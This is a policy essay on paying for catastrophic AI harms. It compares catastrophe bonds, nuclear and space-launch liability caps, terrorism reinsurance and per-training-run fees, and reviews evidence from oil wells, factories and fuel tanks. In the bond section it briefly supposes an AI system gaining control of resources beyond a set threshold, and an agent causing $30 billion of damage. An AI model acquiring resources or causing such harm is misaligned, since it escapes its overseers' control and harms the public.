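AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays the investors an annual return called a coupon. If a defined AI disaster occurs, the entity uses the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose some or all of it. Because the money is set aside in advance, victims don't have to rely on the investors staying solvent, as they would have to rely on rival developers if those developers covered the loss.

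The essay assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year, the same probability as in the example. They would demand far more than 2 percent because nobody knows the true risk, and the essay estimates a coupon of 10 to 14 percent. For a bond covering the $20 billion shortfall, the developer would pay $2 billion to $2.8 billion a year, although the expected loss is only $400 million. No developer would choose to pay that for damages it could never have paid itself. The law would therefore have to require a bond of this size, which the essay suggests as a possible condition for a license.

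The coupon would depend partly on an independent index of each developer's precautions, so that safer developers paid less. If the $200 million precaution halved the coupon on a $20 billion bond, the developer would save at least $1 billion a year and would take the precaution. The reward could be too large, because the precaution prevents only $300 million of expected harm. The index would also have to measure real safety, or developers would spend the money on improving their scores instead.

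The first bonds would be much smaller. The essay assumes that five leading developers would each pay about $10 million a year, which would support bonds totaling $350 million to $500 million. A developer that halved its coupon would then save $5 million a year, too little to justify spending $200 million on a precaution. The essay suggests that legal requirements and wider participation could expand the market to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

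The table shows who would bear the $30 billion under each arrangement, assuming that the victims win in court and all the bond money is available for this one disaster.

| Arrangement | Developer | Rivals | Investors | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $10B | $0 | $0 | $20B |
| Shared residual liability | $10B | $20B | $0 | $0 |
| $500M bond | $10B | $0 | $0.5B | $19.5B |
| $5B bond | $10B | $0 | $5B | $15B |
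| $20B bond | $10B | $0 | $20B | $0 |

Thin data would make the price of these bonds unreliable. By the essay's formula, investors who put the expected annual loss at 4 percent would demand twice the coupon, or $4 billion to $5.6 billion a year for the $20 billion bond. The essay argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would be a sign that AI was more dangerous than developers or regulators had assumed. It could also mean that investors dislike a risk they can't measure. They might also stay away because an AI disaster would probably lower the price of their technology shares. The essay suggests that they could protect themselves by betting against those shares.

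The hardest part is defining the disaster. If payment depends on a court finding the developer liable, victims may wait years for it. Payment triggered by a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would come faster but might not match the harm. An agent could do $30 billion of damage without crossing the line, and the bond would pay nothing. The bond could instead pay when AI losses across the industry passed a certain total, which would avoid arguments over which company was responsible but weaken each company's reason to be careful. The essay suggests that a measurable event could move the money into escrow until a court confirms liability. That would protect the money during the lawsuit, but victims would still wait for the verdict.

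## Nuclear power and space launch: capped liability with public money behind it

The bonds and shared-liability schemes proposed for AI would leave some losses uncovered once the money ran out. Congress faced the same problem with nuclear reactors in 1957 and commercial rockets in 1988. Both times it decided in advance who would pay for each part of a disaster, relieved the companies of some of the largest losses, and left much of the rest to taxpayers.

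### The layers of a reactor accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the owners of American nuclear power plants can owe the public after an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts for large reactors.

| Damage to the public | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | The plant's private liability insurer |
| Next $15 billion | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor |
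| Next $0.75 billion | The same owners, through a 5 percent surcharge |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, until Congress decides |

The owners pay into the second layer only after an accident has used up the first. Each owner then pays the same amount per reactor, wherever the accident happened. The act sets out a procedure for Congress to consider further compensation if the damage exceeds both layers, but it does not specify where the money would come from.

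The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* lists what victims can claim for, including injury, illness, death, property damage and evacuees' living costs. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must give up most of its legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

The statutory definition in USLegal's *Public Liability Law and Legal Definition* also covers state and local governments' reasonable extra costs of responding to an accident or a precautionary evacuation. The city of Flagstaff could not recover such costs after its railway accident, but Congress has changed the rule for nuclear accidents. The definition excludes claims arising from acts of war, workers' compensation claims by employees at the site, and damage to property that is part of the plant.

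The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Insurers advanced money to evacuated families and asked them to return what they didn't spend. They also paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action for economic loss. The total was about $71 million, including legal costs. No American accident has required money from the second layer.

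Payment for a larger accident could be slow. Owners owe at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full levy would take over six years.

### The owner's plant and the owner's share

Price-Anderson money doesn't pay to repair or clean up the plant. The NRC separately requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site for that work. It added the requirement after Three Mile Island because it feared that owners might be unable to afford a cleanup. If the owner can't pay to make a ruined reactor safe, the loss no longer falls on the owner alone.

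The levy charges the company responsible for an accident the same amount per reactor as owners that had no part in it. Suppose a company with a single reactor causes $16.3 billion of damage to the public. Its insurer pays $500 million, the company pays $165.9 million, or about 1 percent of the damage, and the owners of the other 94 reactors pay about $15.6 billion. Friedman's plan for AI would be harsher on the responsible developer, because its rivals would pay only after its own money ran out.

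Liability therefore gives a reactor owner little reason to be careful. But the owner could lose a plant worth billions of dollars and needs the NRC's permission to operate. The other owners have $15.6 billion at stake, so they have good reason to watch that owner.

They do this partly through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body. Trout (2024) recounts in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the institute once got a utility's two top executives dismissed by taking its unheeded warnings to the company's board and the NRC. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual and the only company that currently sells the required property insurance, makes its members join the institute. A severe accident can destroy the reactor as well as harm the neighbors, so the plant's insurer has a reason to prevent it. In the AI outage example, the developer's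 own losses were too small to give its property insurer much reason to act.

Smaller reactors may do less damage in an accident, but their owners can leave a larger share of it to taxpayers. A plant with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors would need at most $74 million of liability insurance and would be exempt from the levy. The federal government would pay for damage above the insurance, up to a total of $560 million.

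The government covers the whole liability of the contractors that run the Department of Energy's own nuclear facilities, up to $16.6 billion per accident. Because those contractors pay no damages, other penalties are meant to make them careful. The department can fine them for safety violations, and employees and directors who knowingly and willfully break the rules can face criminal penalties.

### What a launch license counts

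The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial space launches. It separates the question of whether a rocket may fly from the question of who pays if it crashes. The safety test is in Part 450 of its regulations, which eCFR's *Safety criteria*, the government's online text, reproduces. For each launch, the main limits are:

- an expected 0.0001 casualties among the public, or one for every 10,000 launches
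- a one-in-a-million chance that any particular member of the public becomes a casualty
- a one-in-a-million chance that dangerous debris hits an aircraft
- a one-in-a-thousand chance of disabling a critical asset, such as a facility that a federal agency depends on

The test does not count the loss of the operator's own rocket. A launch with a 50 percent chance of destroying the rocket over empty ocean can pass, while one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring one bystander fails because its expected casualties are ten times the limit. The limit for critical assets also excludes facilities near the pad that support the launch.

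An operator may have to destroy its own rocket to protect the public. Many rockets carry a flight safety system that ends the flight if the rocket strays beyond set limits. The operator must design those limits so that the system doesn't end a flight when doing so would put more people in danger than letting the rocket fly on.

California's SB 53 sets a minimum size for the harm but no probability. The FAA test combines probability with the number of casualties, so an unlikely disaster and a more likely small accident can count equally. As a separate safeguard against failures that could hurt many people at once, the FAA requires the operator to be ready to abort the flight, to show that any foreseeable failure would cause at most 0.001 casualties on average, or to prove that the vehicle is reliable enough.

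A similar limit for AI would be easy to write but hard to apply. Engineers can model where debris from a launch will fall, and the FAA requires their methods to be consistent with past mishaps or other valid benchmarks. No comparable method exists for calculating the expected casualties from releasing an AI model.

The FAA also acts when nobody is hurt. In May 2026, the booster of SpaceX's Starship hit the water hard after some of its engines failed to restart as planned. The agency had no reports of public injury or damage to public property, but it told SpaceX to investigate before launching again, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026). Failing to complete a launch as planned can be grounds for such an investigation. An investigation therefore doesn't require the kind of harm that liability insurance covers,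 and the delay gives the company a financial reason to avoid near misses.

Some losses to outsiders still count for little. ProPublica's *How Elon Musk’s SpaceX Rockets Put Passenger Planes at Risk* reports that Starship exploded at unexpected points on three of its five flights in 2025, twice raining debris over busy air routes. One plane with 283 people aboard ran low on fuel and had to cross a debris zone to reach an airport. The FAA had predicted "minor or minimal" effects on air traffic, and it did not suspend or revoke the license. No debris hit an aircraft, so the airlines lost only money, through extra fuel and delays, and the casualty limits don't count financial losses. The FAA did later schedule Starship's ninth flight for a time of low air traffic, according to Wccftech's *SpaceX Gets FAA Starship Flight 9 Approval*.

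### The maximum probable loss

The FAA's insurance requirement, in Part 440 of its regulations, starts from a "maximum probable loss". This is the largest loss from injury or property damage that the agency considers reasonably likely. eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* sets a different probability cut-off for each group of victims:

- For third parties, the FAA includes losses with a chance of at least one in 10 million. The company must buy that much liability insurance, up to $500 million.
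- For government property and personnel involved in the launch, it includes losses with a chance of at least one in 100,000. The company must insure the government's property for up to $100 million.

Either requirement can be lower if insurers do not offer that much cover at a reasonable cost. The one-in-10-million cut-off includes rarer and usually larger losses, so the method protects strangers more than it protects the government's own launch pads.

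If third parties' claims exceed the required insurance, the federal government may pay up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today. Congress would have to provide the money, and the government would not pay for harm resulting from the company's willful misconduct. Whoever is legally liable usually bears any losses above the federal limit, though the regulation's wording on this point is hard to follow.

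The insurance rules favor prompt payment to victims over control of the company's conduct. The policy must pay from the first dollar of damage unless the company has set aside money for a deductible. The insurer must pay victims even if the company broke the policy's conditions or failed to pay its premium. Under such a rule, an AI insurer could not make a developer follow its safety advice by threatening to refuse a claim, though it could still charge a careless developer a higher premium.

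### One Falcon Heavy flight

The FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation License* (2024) for SpaceX's Falcon rockets lists the insurance required for particular missions. The Falcon Heavy that carried the Jupiter 3 communications satellite in July 2023 needed $500 million of third-party insurance and $100 million for government property, the highest amounts the FAA can require. Many flights carrying SpaceX's Starlink satellites needed only $53 million of third-party insurance.

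Jupiter 3 reached orbit safely. Suppose instead that the rocket had crashed, causing $3 billion of damage to outsiders, $250 million of damage to the launch site, and $50 million of losses from airline delays.

| Loss | Who would have paid |
|---|---|
| $3B in injuries and outsiders' property | Insurer $500M, federal government $2.5B |
| $250M at the government launch site | Insurer $100M, federal government $150M |
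| $50M in airline delays | The airlines |
| The rocket | SpaceX |
| The satellite | Its owner or the owner's insurer |

SpaceX would have paid for its rocket and its insurance premiums, but nothing more for the injured outsiders. Taxpayers would have paid $2.65 billion. The airlines would have covered the cost of their own delays, because the regulations define property damage as harm to tangible property.

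The federal promise may still be cheap. If the FAA's estimate for a Starlink flight is right, the chance of third-party losses above $53 million is less than one in 10 million. Even if every such accident used up the full $4 billion, the indemnity's expected cost would be under $400 per flight. The same reasoning does not work for Jupiter 3, because its requirement was at the legal ceiling of $500 million and the FAA may have estimated a larger possible loss. The FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation License* (2024) for Starship's third flight set the same requirement.

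### Is the cap a subsidy?

Supporters of Price-Anderson argue that it gives victims a reliable source of money. The American Nuclear Society, a professional association, points out that a right to sue is no use once the defendant has run out of assets. It adds that many equipment suppliers would probably have stayed out of the industry without some limit on their liability.

Critics call the cap a subsidy that spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents. A safety measure that reduced the damage from an accident from $90 billion to $20 billion would save society $70 billion but save reactor owners nothing in damages, because both amounts are above the cap. The owners would have a financial reason to buy it only if it also protected their plants.

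Supporters can reply that even without a cap, a utility worth $10 billion would save nothing, since both accidents would bankrupt it. The cap weakens deterrence mainly for owners rich enough to pay more than their share of the levy. Some American utilities are that rich, so the critics have a point, but the cap causes only part of the gap they describe.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the subsidy was worth about $600,000 a year for each reactor, less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant. Any such estimate is uncertain because it depends on the chance of a very large accident. As a rough illustration, if a reactor has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of causing $90 billion of damage, the $73.7 billion above the cap has an expected cost of about $740,000 a year. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected cost is $7.4 million a year. For comparison,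 the average premium for the first $500 million of cover at a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025.

The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Three reactors released radiation, so in a similar American disaster every reactor owner would owe three levies, raising the liability cap to $47.8 billion. Congress would still have to decide what to do about the remaining $42 billion or more.

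Illinois's SB 3444 would have freed merely careless AI developers from liability for the largest disasters without creating a fund for victims. The Price-Anderson Act also limits liability for nuclear accidents, but it first provides $16.3 billion for victims' claims and removes most of the plant owner's legal defenses. An AI developer that cites nuclear power as a precedent for limited liability should expect to accept those conditions, along with a licensing agency that can keep it from operating.

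### A nuclear-style cap for AI

Trout proposes adapting this system for what he calls "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause, or could easily have caused, catastrophic losses. A law might define them by the cost of the damage, how the model failed, the kind of weapon involved, or whether the event affected critical infrastructure. Frontier developers' liability for these events would have three features.

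The developer's liability would be strict, though it could still argue that a victim had wrongly caused the harm or failed to limit it. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer and not, for example, the company that used the model. Trout expects this to reduce lawsuits and let insurers commit more money to a single policy. He argues that developers are usually best placed to prevent harm, particularly as models become more autonomous. But a business using a dangerous agent would have less reason to supervise it.

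Finally, the liability would be capped, and developers would have to insure against it. Trout answers the moral hazard objection by noting that bankruptcy already limits what any company pays. He argues that a cap well above what the developer could pay, with compulsory insurance, would make more money available to victims than unlimited liability does now. Without a cap, he thinks, insurance would be too expensive and would discourage responsible innovation.

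He suggests that raising the cap much above a figure such as $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful and would only make them do less. But society may need them to do less. If a model brings $10 billion in benefits and $15 billion in expected harm, a cap that excludes half of that harm would make the release look worthwhile to the developer.

Developers have also become much richer since Trout wrote. With about $237 billion in cash and short-term investments after its share offering, Anthropic could now pay more than $200 billion on its own, at least until its other bills came due. A cap at that level would reduce its liability, so the answer to the moral hazard objection would require a higher cap. But insurers may not be able to offer even $200 billion in coverage. In 2024, all American property and casualty insurers together had a surplus of $1.08 trillion to back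 every policy they had sold, according to Webel's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* (2025).

### Terrorism insurance without an upfront premium

If private insurers can't cover the largest AI losses, the federal government could act as a backstop, as it has done for terrorism since 2002. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, and the government promises to pay part of the insurers' losses. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this promise.

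The program takes effect only if the Treasury certifies an attack and insured losses for the year exceed $200 million. Each insurer then pays claims up to a deductible equal to 20 percent of its premiums for the relevant types of business insurance. The government pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above that. For example, an insurer with $10 billion in premiums and $12 billion in terrorism claims would pay the first $2 billion. The government would pay $8 billion of the other $10 billion, so the insurer would pay $4 billion in all.

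Neither the government nor the insurers have to pay for the part of total losses above $100 billion. For medium-sized losses, the Treasury must later recover its money, plus a markup, through a surcharge on business insurance policies. It may choose not to recover its payments for the largest losses.

The program has never paid a claim. Terrorism cover has become widely available, and insurers collected an estimated $68.3 billion in premiums for it between 2003 and 2023. Congress meant the program to last three years but has repeatedly extended it, and it now runs until the end of 2027. *Senate Committee Sends TRIA Reauthorization to the Floor* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the House passed an extension in June 2026 and that a Senate committee voted 24 to 0 in September to extend the program through 2037. A temporary AI backstop might be just as hard to end.

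Free reinsurance is easier to justify for terrorism than for AI. The owner of an office tower can add guards but can do little about whether terrorists attack the country, so insurance does not make attacks much more likely. An AI developer has more control over its risk because it decides which models to train and release. If a backstop charged nothing in advance and then recovered its costs from all policyholders equally, a careless developer would gain at the expense of careful ones.

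Even an attack that used AI might not qualify for much federal money. The program reimburses insurers only for claims they have to pay, and most commercial policies exclude damage from nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological causes. If a terrorist used a model to make a biological weapon, many businesses would have no insurance claim, and the government would not reimburse those losses. The new exclusions for generative AI might create a similar gap.

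### Charging for each training run

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government charge AI developers in advance for the protection it gives them. Trout argues that taxpayers already insure developers for free, because no government can credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a vital industry collapse. A fee would at least make developers pay for some of that risk.

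He criticizes how the government priced its nuclear indemnities. It charged a fixed rate on a plant's maximum power output, so after choosing the plant's size, an owner could do nothing to lower the fee. Under his plan, AI developers above a threshold of effective computing power, a measure that also accounts for more efficient algorithms, would pay a fee based on risk for each training run.

Suppose experts put the chance that a new model causes $10 trillion of damage at one in 10,000. A fee equal to the expected harm would be $1 billion. If a $300 million precaution halved the risk, it would lower the fee by $500 million, so the developer would pay for it. Under strict liability alone, the precaution would save a developer with $237 billion to lose only about $12 million in expected damages, so the developer would reject it. The fee would also give a developer that believes its model is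 harmless a reason to take the precaution, because the fee depends on other people's estimates.

Those estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers themselves. To discourage careless or dishonest answers, Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and they earn more if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. If 40 percent of the experts put the risk above one in 10,000 and the group had expected only 25 percent to do so, those experts would receive a bonus. In theory, telling the truth pays best as long as respondents expect most others to be honest.

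Developers would still want to understate the risk to reduce their fees. Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, requiring most respondents to be independent, and imposing heavy fines for collusion. But the method rewards honesty rather than accuracy, and a group of honest experts can be wrong about a disaster that has never happened. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

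His sample survey question asks how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a disaster. A fee based only on that estimate would repeat the fault he found in the nuclear fees, because a developer could reduce the fee only by training a smaller model. He also mentions individual fees, which the plan needs in order to reward developers for testing their models or improving their safeguards.

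The fees could help pay for safety research through a formula known as quadratic financing. For a project that receives private contributions c₁, c₂ and so on, the government raises the total to

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

The government adds nothing if a single developer gives $4 million, but if four developers give $1 million each, it adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million. The formula directs public money to research that several developers find useful, which is the kind each would prefer to let the others fund. It also gives one developer a reason to pose as four, so the government would have to check for fraud.

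Trout observes that governments, like developers, are judgment-proof against existential risks such as human extinction, meaning they could not pay the damages. A government might borrow to compensate the victims of a $16 trillion disaster like the coronavirus pandemic, but after extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. A fee could still discourage a developer from taking that risk, but it would be a tax, not insurance. A regulator that considered the risk too high would have to forbid the training run.

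## Oil wells, factories and fuel tanks: what firms did when the bearer changed

Proposals to insure AI developers, charge them fees or make them set money aside all assume that a company behaves differently when somebody else starts or stops paying for its accidents. Nobody has tested this on frontier developers yet, but economists have tested it in older industries through natural experiments, in which a change in the law affects some companies and not others. The unaffected companies show roughly what would have happened without the change.

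### Texas oil and gas producers

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner has to plug it, or it may leak methane and contaminate groundwater. Plugging earns nothing, so an owner with few assets may prefer to go bankrupt or disappear, leaving behind what regulators call an orphan well. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2001), written for Texas legislators, warned that the state could become liable for these wells.

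In June 2001, Texas passed a law that made every producer post a bond against cleanup costs. A bond is a financial company's promise to pay the state if the producer doesn't. According to McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*, a producer with up to ten wells needed a $25,000 bond but could put up cash instead. The law moved part of the loss from the state to producers and the companies that sold them bonds.

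*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used this change to test the theory of judgment-proof companies, which implies that a bond should affect small firms far more than large ones.

The state regulator applied the rule to each producer when its annual license came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. Firms couldn't choose their renewal month, so in any month of that year Boomhower could compare producers that already had a bond with similar producers that didn't yet need one. The table, from Boomhower's online appendix, gives the share of producers that left the industry in the year before the rule and in the year it took effect.

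| Producers by size | Left in 2001–02 | Left in 2002–03 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), bond prices depended on a producer's ability to pay for cleanup and on its safety history, and the small firms with the worst environmental records left the industry. Small firms that stayed cut their output by about 5 percent when the rule began to apply to them. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Among the smallest three-fifths of producers, 12.8 percent of the best leases changed hands that year, compared with 3.9 percent in the surrounding years.

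These transfers fit a part of Boomhower's theory that the basic incentive model leaves out. Suppose a drilling site would earn a large firm $100,000 and a small firm $90,000, before $20,000 in expected cleanup costs and damage. If bankruptcy would let the small firm avoid $15,000 of those costs, it can offer the landowner up to $85,000, and the large firm only $80,000. The small firm wins the site although it produces less from it and has less reason to be careful.

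Producers that left the industry abandoned about 8 wells for every 100 leases they had operated before the rule, and about 2.5 after it. Weighted by the number of leases, the rate fell by 65 percent for all producers and by 76 percent for the smallest four-fifths. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25 percent overall but hardly changed among large firms. Well blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas, fell by 69 percent per drilling rig.

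The bond protected the state's budget, but most of the benefit probably went to neighbors. Boomhower estimates that an orphan well does about $120,000 of damage, including $109,000 from the risk to groundwater and only $8,600 from the state's eventual plugging costs. He warns that these figures depend on strong assumptions, such as how much Texas households would pay to keep a water source clean. Even so, a rule based only on the public loss could produce a large gain for third parties, because an operator that plugs its well saves the state money and also reduces the risk to groundwater.

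Such small bonds had a surprisingly large effect. Boomhower puts the average cost of plugging a well and cleaning up the site at $14,300, so a producer that abandoned ten wells would leave $143,000 in costs and a bond covering about a sixth of them. The most likely explanation is that the bond requirement screened producers, since one that no bond seller trusted and that had no cash to put up could not renew its license. But bond sellers also charge for checking their customers, and the extra expense can drive out small firms that would have behaved well. Supporters of a 2003 bill to rewrite the law argued that it would protect small businesses, according to the House Research Organization, which analyzes bills for Texas legislators.

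The evidence on blowouts is weaker than the rest. Half of the blowout records don't identify the drilling permit, so Boomhower could measure the fall only for the whole state, not for small firms. To check whether something else had made Texas drilling safer in those years, he compared Texas with Louisiana, which had no such change in its rules. The estimated fall in blowouts shrank to 51 percent, while the estimates for departures and orphan wells barely moved. Louisiana is an imperfect comparison because it had far fewer producers and more of them were large.

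The list of orphan wells is also incomplete, because the state had already plugged some of them when Boomhower obtained it in 2014. But the state had had more time to plug the older ones, which would make the earlier rate look too low and the improvement look smaller than it was.

### Why Texas still has orphan wells

The Texas Tribune (2025) counted nearly 8,900 orphan wells in Texas, two decades after the bond requirement. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* (Cowan, 2026) reports that the bill for plugging and cleaning up these wells reached a record $202 million in May 2026, and that taxpayers were paying a growing share. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reported that bonds had covered only a sixth of the state's cleanup costs in 2015.

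This doesn't contradict Boomhower's result, which concerns how often departing firms abandoned wells in the few years around the change. It shows that a bond can improve behavior without paying for most of the damage that remains.

Companies can also shed a liability by selling the asset that carries it. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, tracks hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. About 8 percent changed operators in a typical year, and wells that earned little were especially likely to pass to smaller firms. NBER's summary of the research, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), reports that five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than wells that had never been sold. When a large firm sold to a small one, the gap was about 9 points.

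Some of these sales benefit society, because a small firm with low running costs can keep an old well producing for longer. But the seller also sheds a plugging bill of between $20,000 and $180,000 per well, and the buyer may never pay it. Hausman wants rules that apply to every well, whoever owns it. The University of Michigan's Ford School, where she teaches, notes that the financial guarantees states demand are often too low to get wells plugged. Texas has since passed a law that makes owners responsible for plugging wells with no useful life left, and the state must start enforcing it in September 2027.

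### Factories whose parent companies gained protection

In Texas the law made companies responsible for more of the harm they caused. The Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* reduced that responsibility for some owners of American factories.

The federal Superfund law lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) clean up a toxic site and bill the polluter, or order the polluter to do the work. The average cleanup costs $43 million. If the polluter is a subsidiary that can't pay, the bill may pass to its parent company. Some federal appeals courts used to make a parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary or was able to. In *Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had directly run the polluting factory. In those courts' regions, the ruling shifted a risk from parent companies to the public fund that pays when a polluter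 can't, or to the people living nearby.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared factories in those regions with factories where courts had already protected parent companies. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 factories each. They compared factories that belonged to the same parent and factories that used the same chemicals, so differences between careful and careless owners should not distort the result.

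Over the next five years, factories whose parent companies had gained protection increased the toxic waste they put into the ground by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. Changes to equipment and production processes that reduce pollution became 15 to 17 percent less common at these factories. They didn't produce more goods or employ more people.

Shavell's work implies that a parent will spend less on preventing harm when it stops being liable for its subsidiary. In an invented example, a subsidiary has $20 million in assets and faces a possible $43 million cleanup. New equipment costs $1 million and cuts the chance of that cleanup by 3 percentage points. A parent liable for the whole cleanup saves $1.29 million in expected costs, so it buys the equipment. A parent that isn't liable can lose only the subsidiary's $20 million, so it saves only $600,000 in expected costs and doesn't buy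 it.

Pollution rose mainly at subsidiaries that were already short of money, and at those whose parents were near financial distress or had other environmental debts. This pattern also fits, because a parent's protection is worth little if its subsidiary can pay the bill anyway. The average rise of 5 to 9 percent therefore understates the change at some factories. For example, if all the factories had polluted equally and a fifth of them accounted for all of a 7 percent rise, emissions at those factories would have risen by about 35 percent. Pollution also rose more where executives stood to earn more from swings in the share price.

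Investors seem to have noticed the transfer. Shares in parent companies with a lot at stake rose by about 1 percent around the oral arguments in the case. Some of that gain probably reflected losses that the public or the neighbors could now expect to bear.

Oren Sussman, a finance professor at Oxford who discussed the research at a 2019 conference, called its execution careful (Sussman, 2019, in *Discussion*). But Akey and Appel's 2018 draft put the increase at 10 percent, so the estimate depends somewhat on how they analyze the data. They measured waste in pounds, which is a poor measure of how many people it harmed. Factories also report their own emissions, and a parent company with less to fear from a lawsuit might report more honestly. The drop in spending on prevention makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

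### Does liability always change behavior?

Other research on industrial pollution is more mixed. Akey and Appel cite work from 2002 that links strict liability to fewer environmental accidents. They also cite a 2017 study of the chemical company DuPont by Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales, who argue that firms can fully understand their legal liability for pollution and still not be deterred by it.

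The incentive model can explain this if a company thinks it will probably escape detection or will pay only decades later. A cleanup bill of $100 million that is 20 percent likely and 30 years away is equivalent to about $4.6 million today at 5 percent interest. A company would therefore reject a $10 million precaution that prevented it, even though the precaution might be worth more than that to the people drinking the water.

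Economists also disagree about whether financial trouble makes companies reckless. Akey and Appel's results suggest that it does, but they acknowledge that several studies of other industries found no such effect. Unlike shareholders, managers might lose their jobs in a bankruptcy, which gives them a reason to be careful.

Liability can also change who does the dangerous work without making anyone safer. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins argued in 1990 that the threat of very large claims encouraged companies to hand risky activities to separate firms. The sales of old oil wells fit this pattern.

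### Underground fuel tanks

Gas stations store fuel in underground tanks, which can leak for months before anyone notices. EPA rules from 1988 require tank owners to show that they can pay for a leak, including both the cleanup and compensation for injured third parties (EPA, 2014). According to a 2012 article in a Cato Institute magazine, owners needed at least $1 million of coverage per leak, while the average cleanup cost $125,000. They could buy private insurance or, in more than 30 states, join a public fund.

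Many of those funds got their money from taxes on gasoline, so membership cost an owner with a rusty tank almost nothing. By August 1995 Michigan's fund had approved $67 million in payments but could pay out only about $1.5 million a month. The state then closed it to new claims and left owners to buy private insurance, while neighboring Illinois and Indiana kept their public funds. After that change, losses in Michigan fell on insurers, and on tank owners through their premiums, rather than on the public.

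*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) uses the history of these programs to compare insurance with two other policies. Fines after a leak don't deter small firms that would go bankrupt before paying them. Rules about tank maintenance fail when the agency has too few inspectors to check every station. An insurer that adjusts its premium to the risk can succeed where both fail, because it collects the premium before a leak and has its own money at stake. *Insurance markets in environmental regulation*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the study as a comparison between Michigan and the other two states.

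*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, a companion study by Yin, Kunreuther and White, gives the best-known estimate of the effect. It analyzed individual tank sites over 14 years and found that replacing the public fund with private insurance cut leaks by more than 20 percent. In one state, that meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years and avoided over $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental harm.

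Suppose an old tank has a 5 percent chance of leaking each year and a new one has a 1 percent chance. At $125,000 per cleanup, replacing the tank prevents $5,000 of expected losses a year. If the new tank costs $4,000 a year, the owner should replace the old one, but a public fund that charges every owner the same gives them no reason to. An insurer can offer a discount of up to $5,000 a year for the new tank. Yin, Kunreuther and White found that the improvement happened this way, with owners closing or replacing leak-prone tanks before they failed.

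The study therefore tests a narrower claim than Boomhower's. Even the public fund ensured there was money for a cleanup, so the change was in whether an owner's bill depended on the risk.

Some of the missing leaks may have happened but gone unreported, because the law also changed owners' reasons to report them. Under a public fund, reporting a leak brought in money for the cleanup, while a privately insured owner might fear a higher premium or a refused claim. Still, the early closure of old tanks suggests that much of the fall was real. Only one state made the switch, so anything else that changed in Michigan at the same time could also have affected the result.

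Private insurance apparently didn't settle the matter in Michigan either. In 2012 the state created an expert panel on tank cleanup, the UST System Cleanup Advisory Board, whose report included an EPA study of how well tank insurance worked.

### Which lessons carry over to AI?

*Bestfoods* is probably the closest match for frontier AI, because some developers have parent companies. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and SpaceX owns xAI. A parent that could lose only what it had put into its AI subsidiary would have less reason to pay for safety than one that had to cover all of the subsidiary's debts. A company could also create such a subsidiary to sell its riskiest agents.

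The protected factories made fewer expensive changes to production, but Akey and Appel found no change in cheaper measures such as better record-keeping. An AI developer under less financial pressure to be safe might likewise keep publishing its safety framework but spend less on the work it describes, and a regulator that read only the documents might not notice.

For accidents of moderate size, today's leading AI developers resemble the largest Texas oil producers more than the small ones. The bond rule hardly affected Texas firms that could already pay, and a developer as large as Anthropic can pay for a $1 billion accident without a bond. In a $10 trillion catastrophe, the same company would be judgment-proof, unable to pay the damages, like a small producer with no money. But nobody sells the roughly $1.7 trillion bond needed to cover a sixth of that loss.

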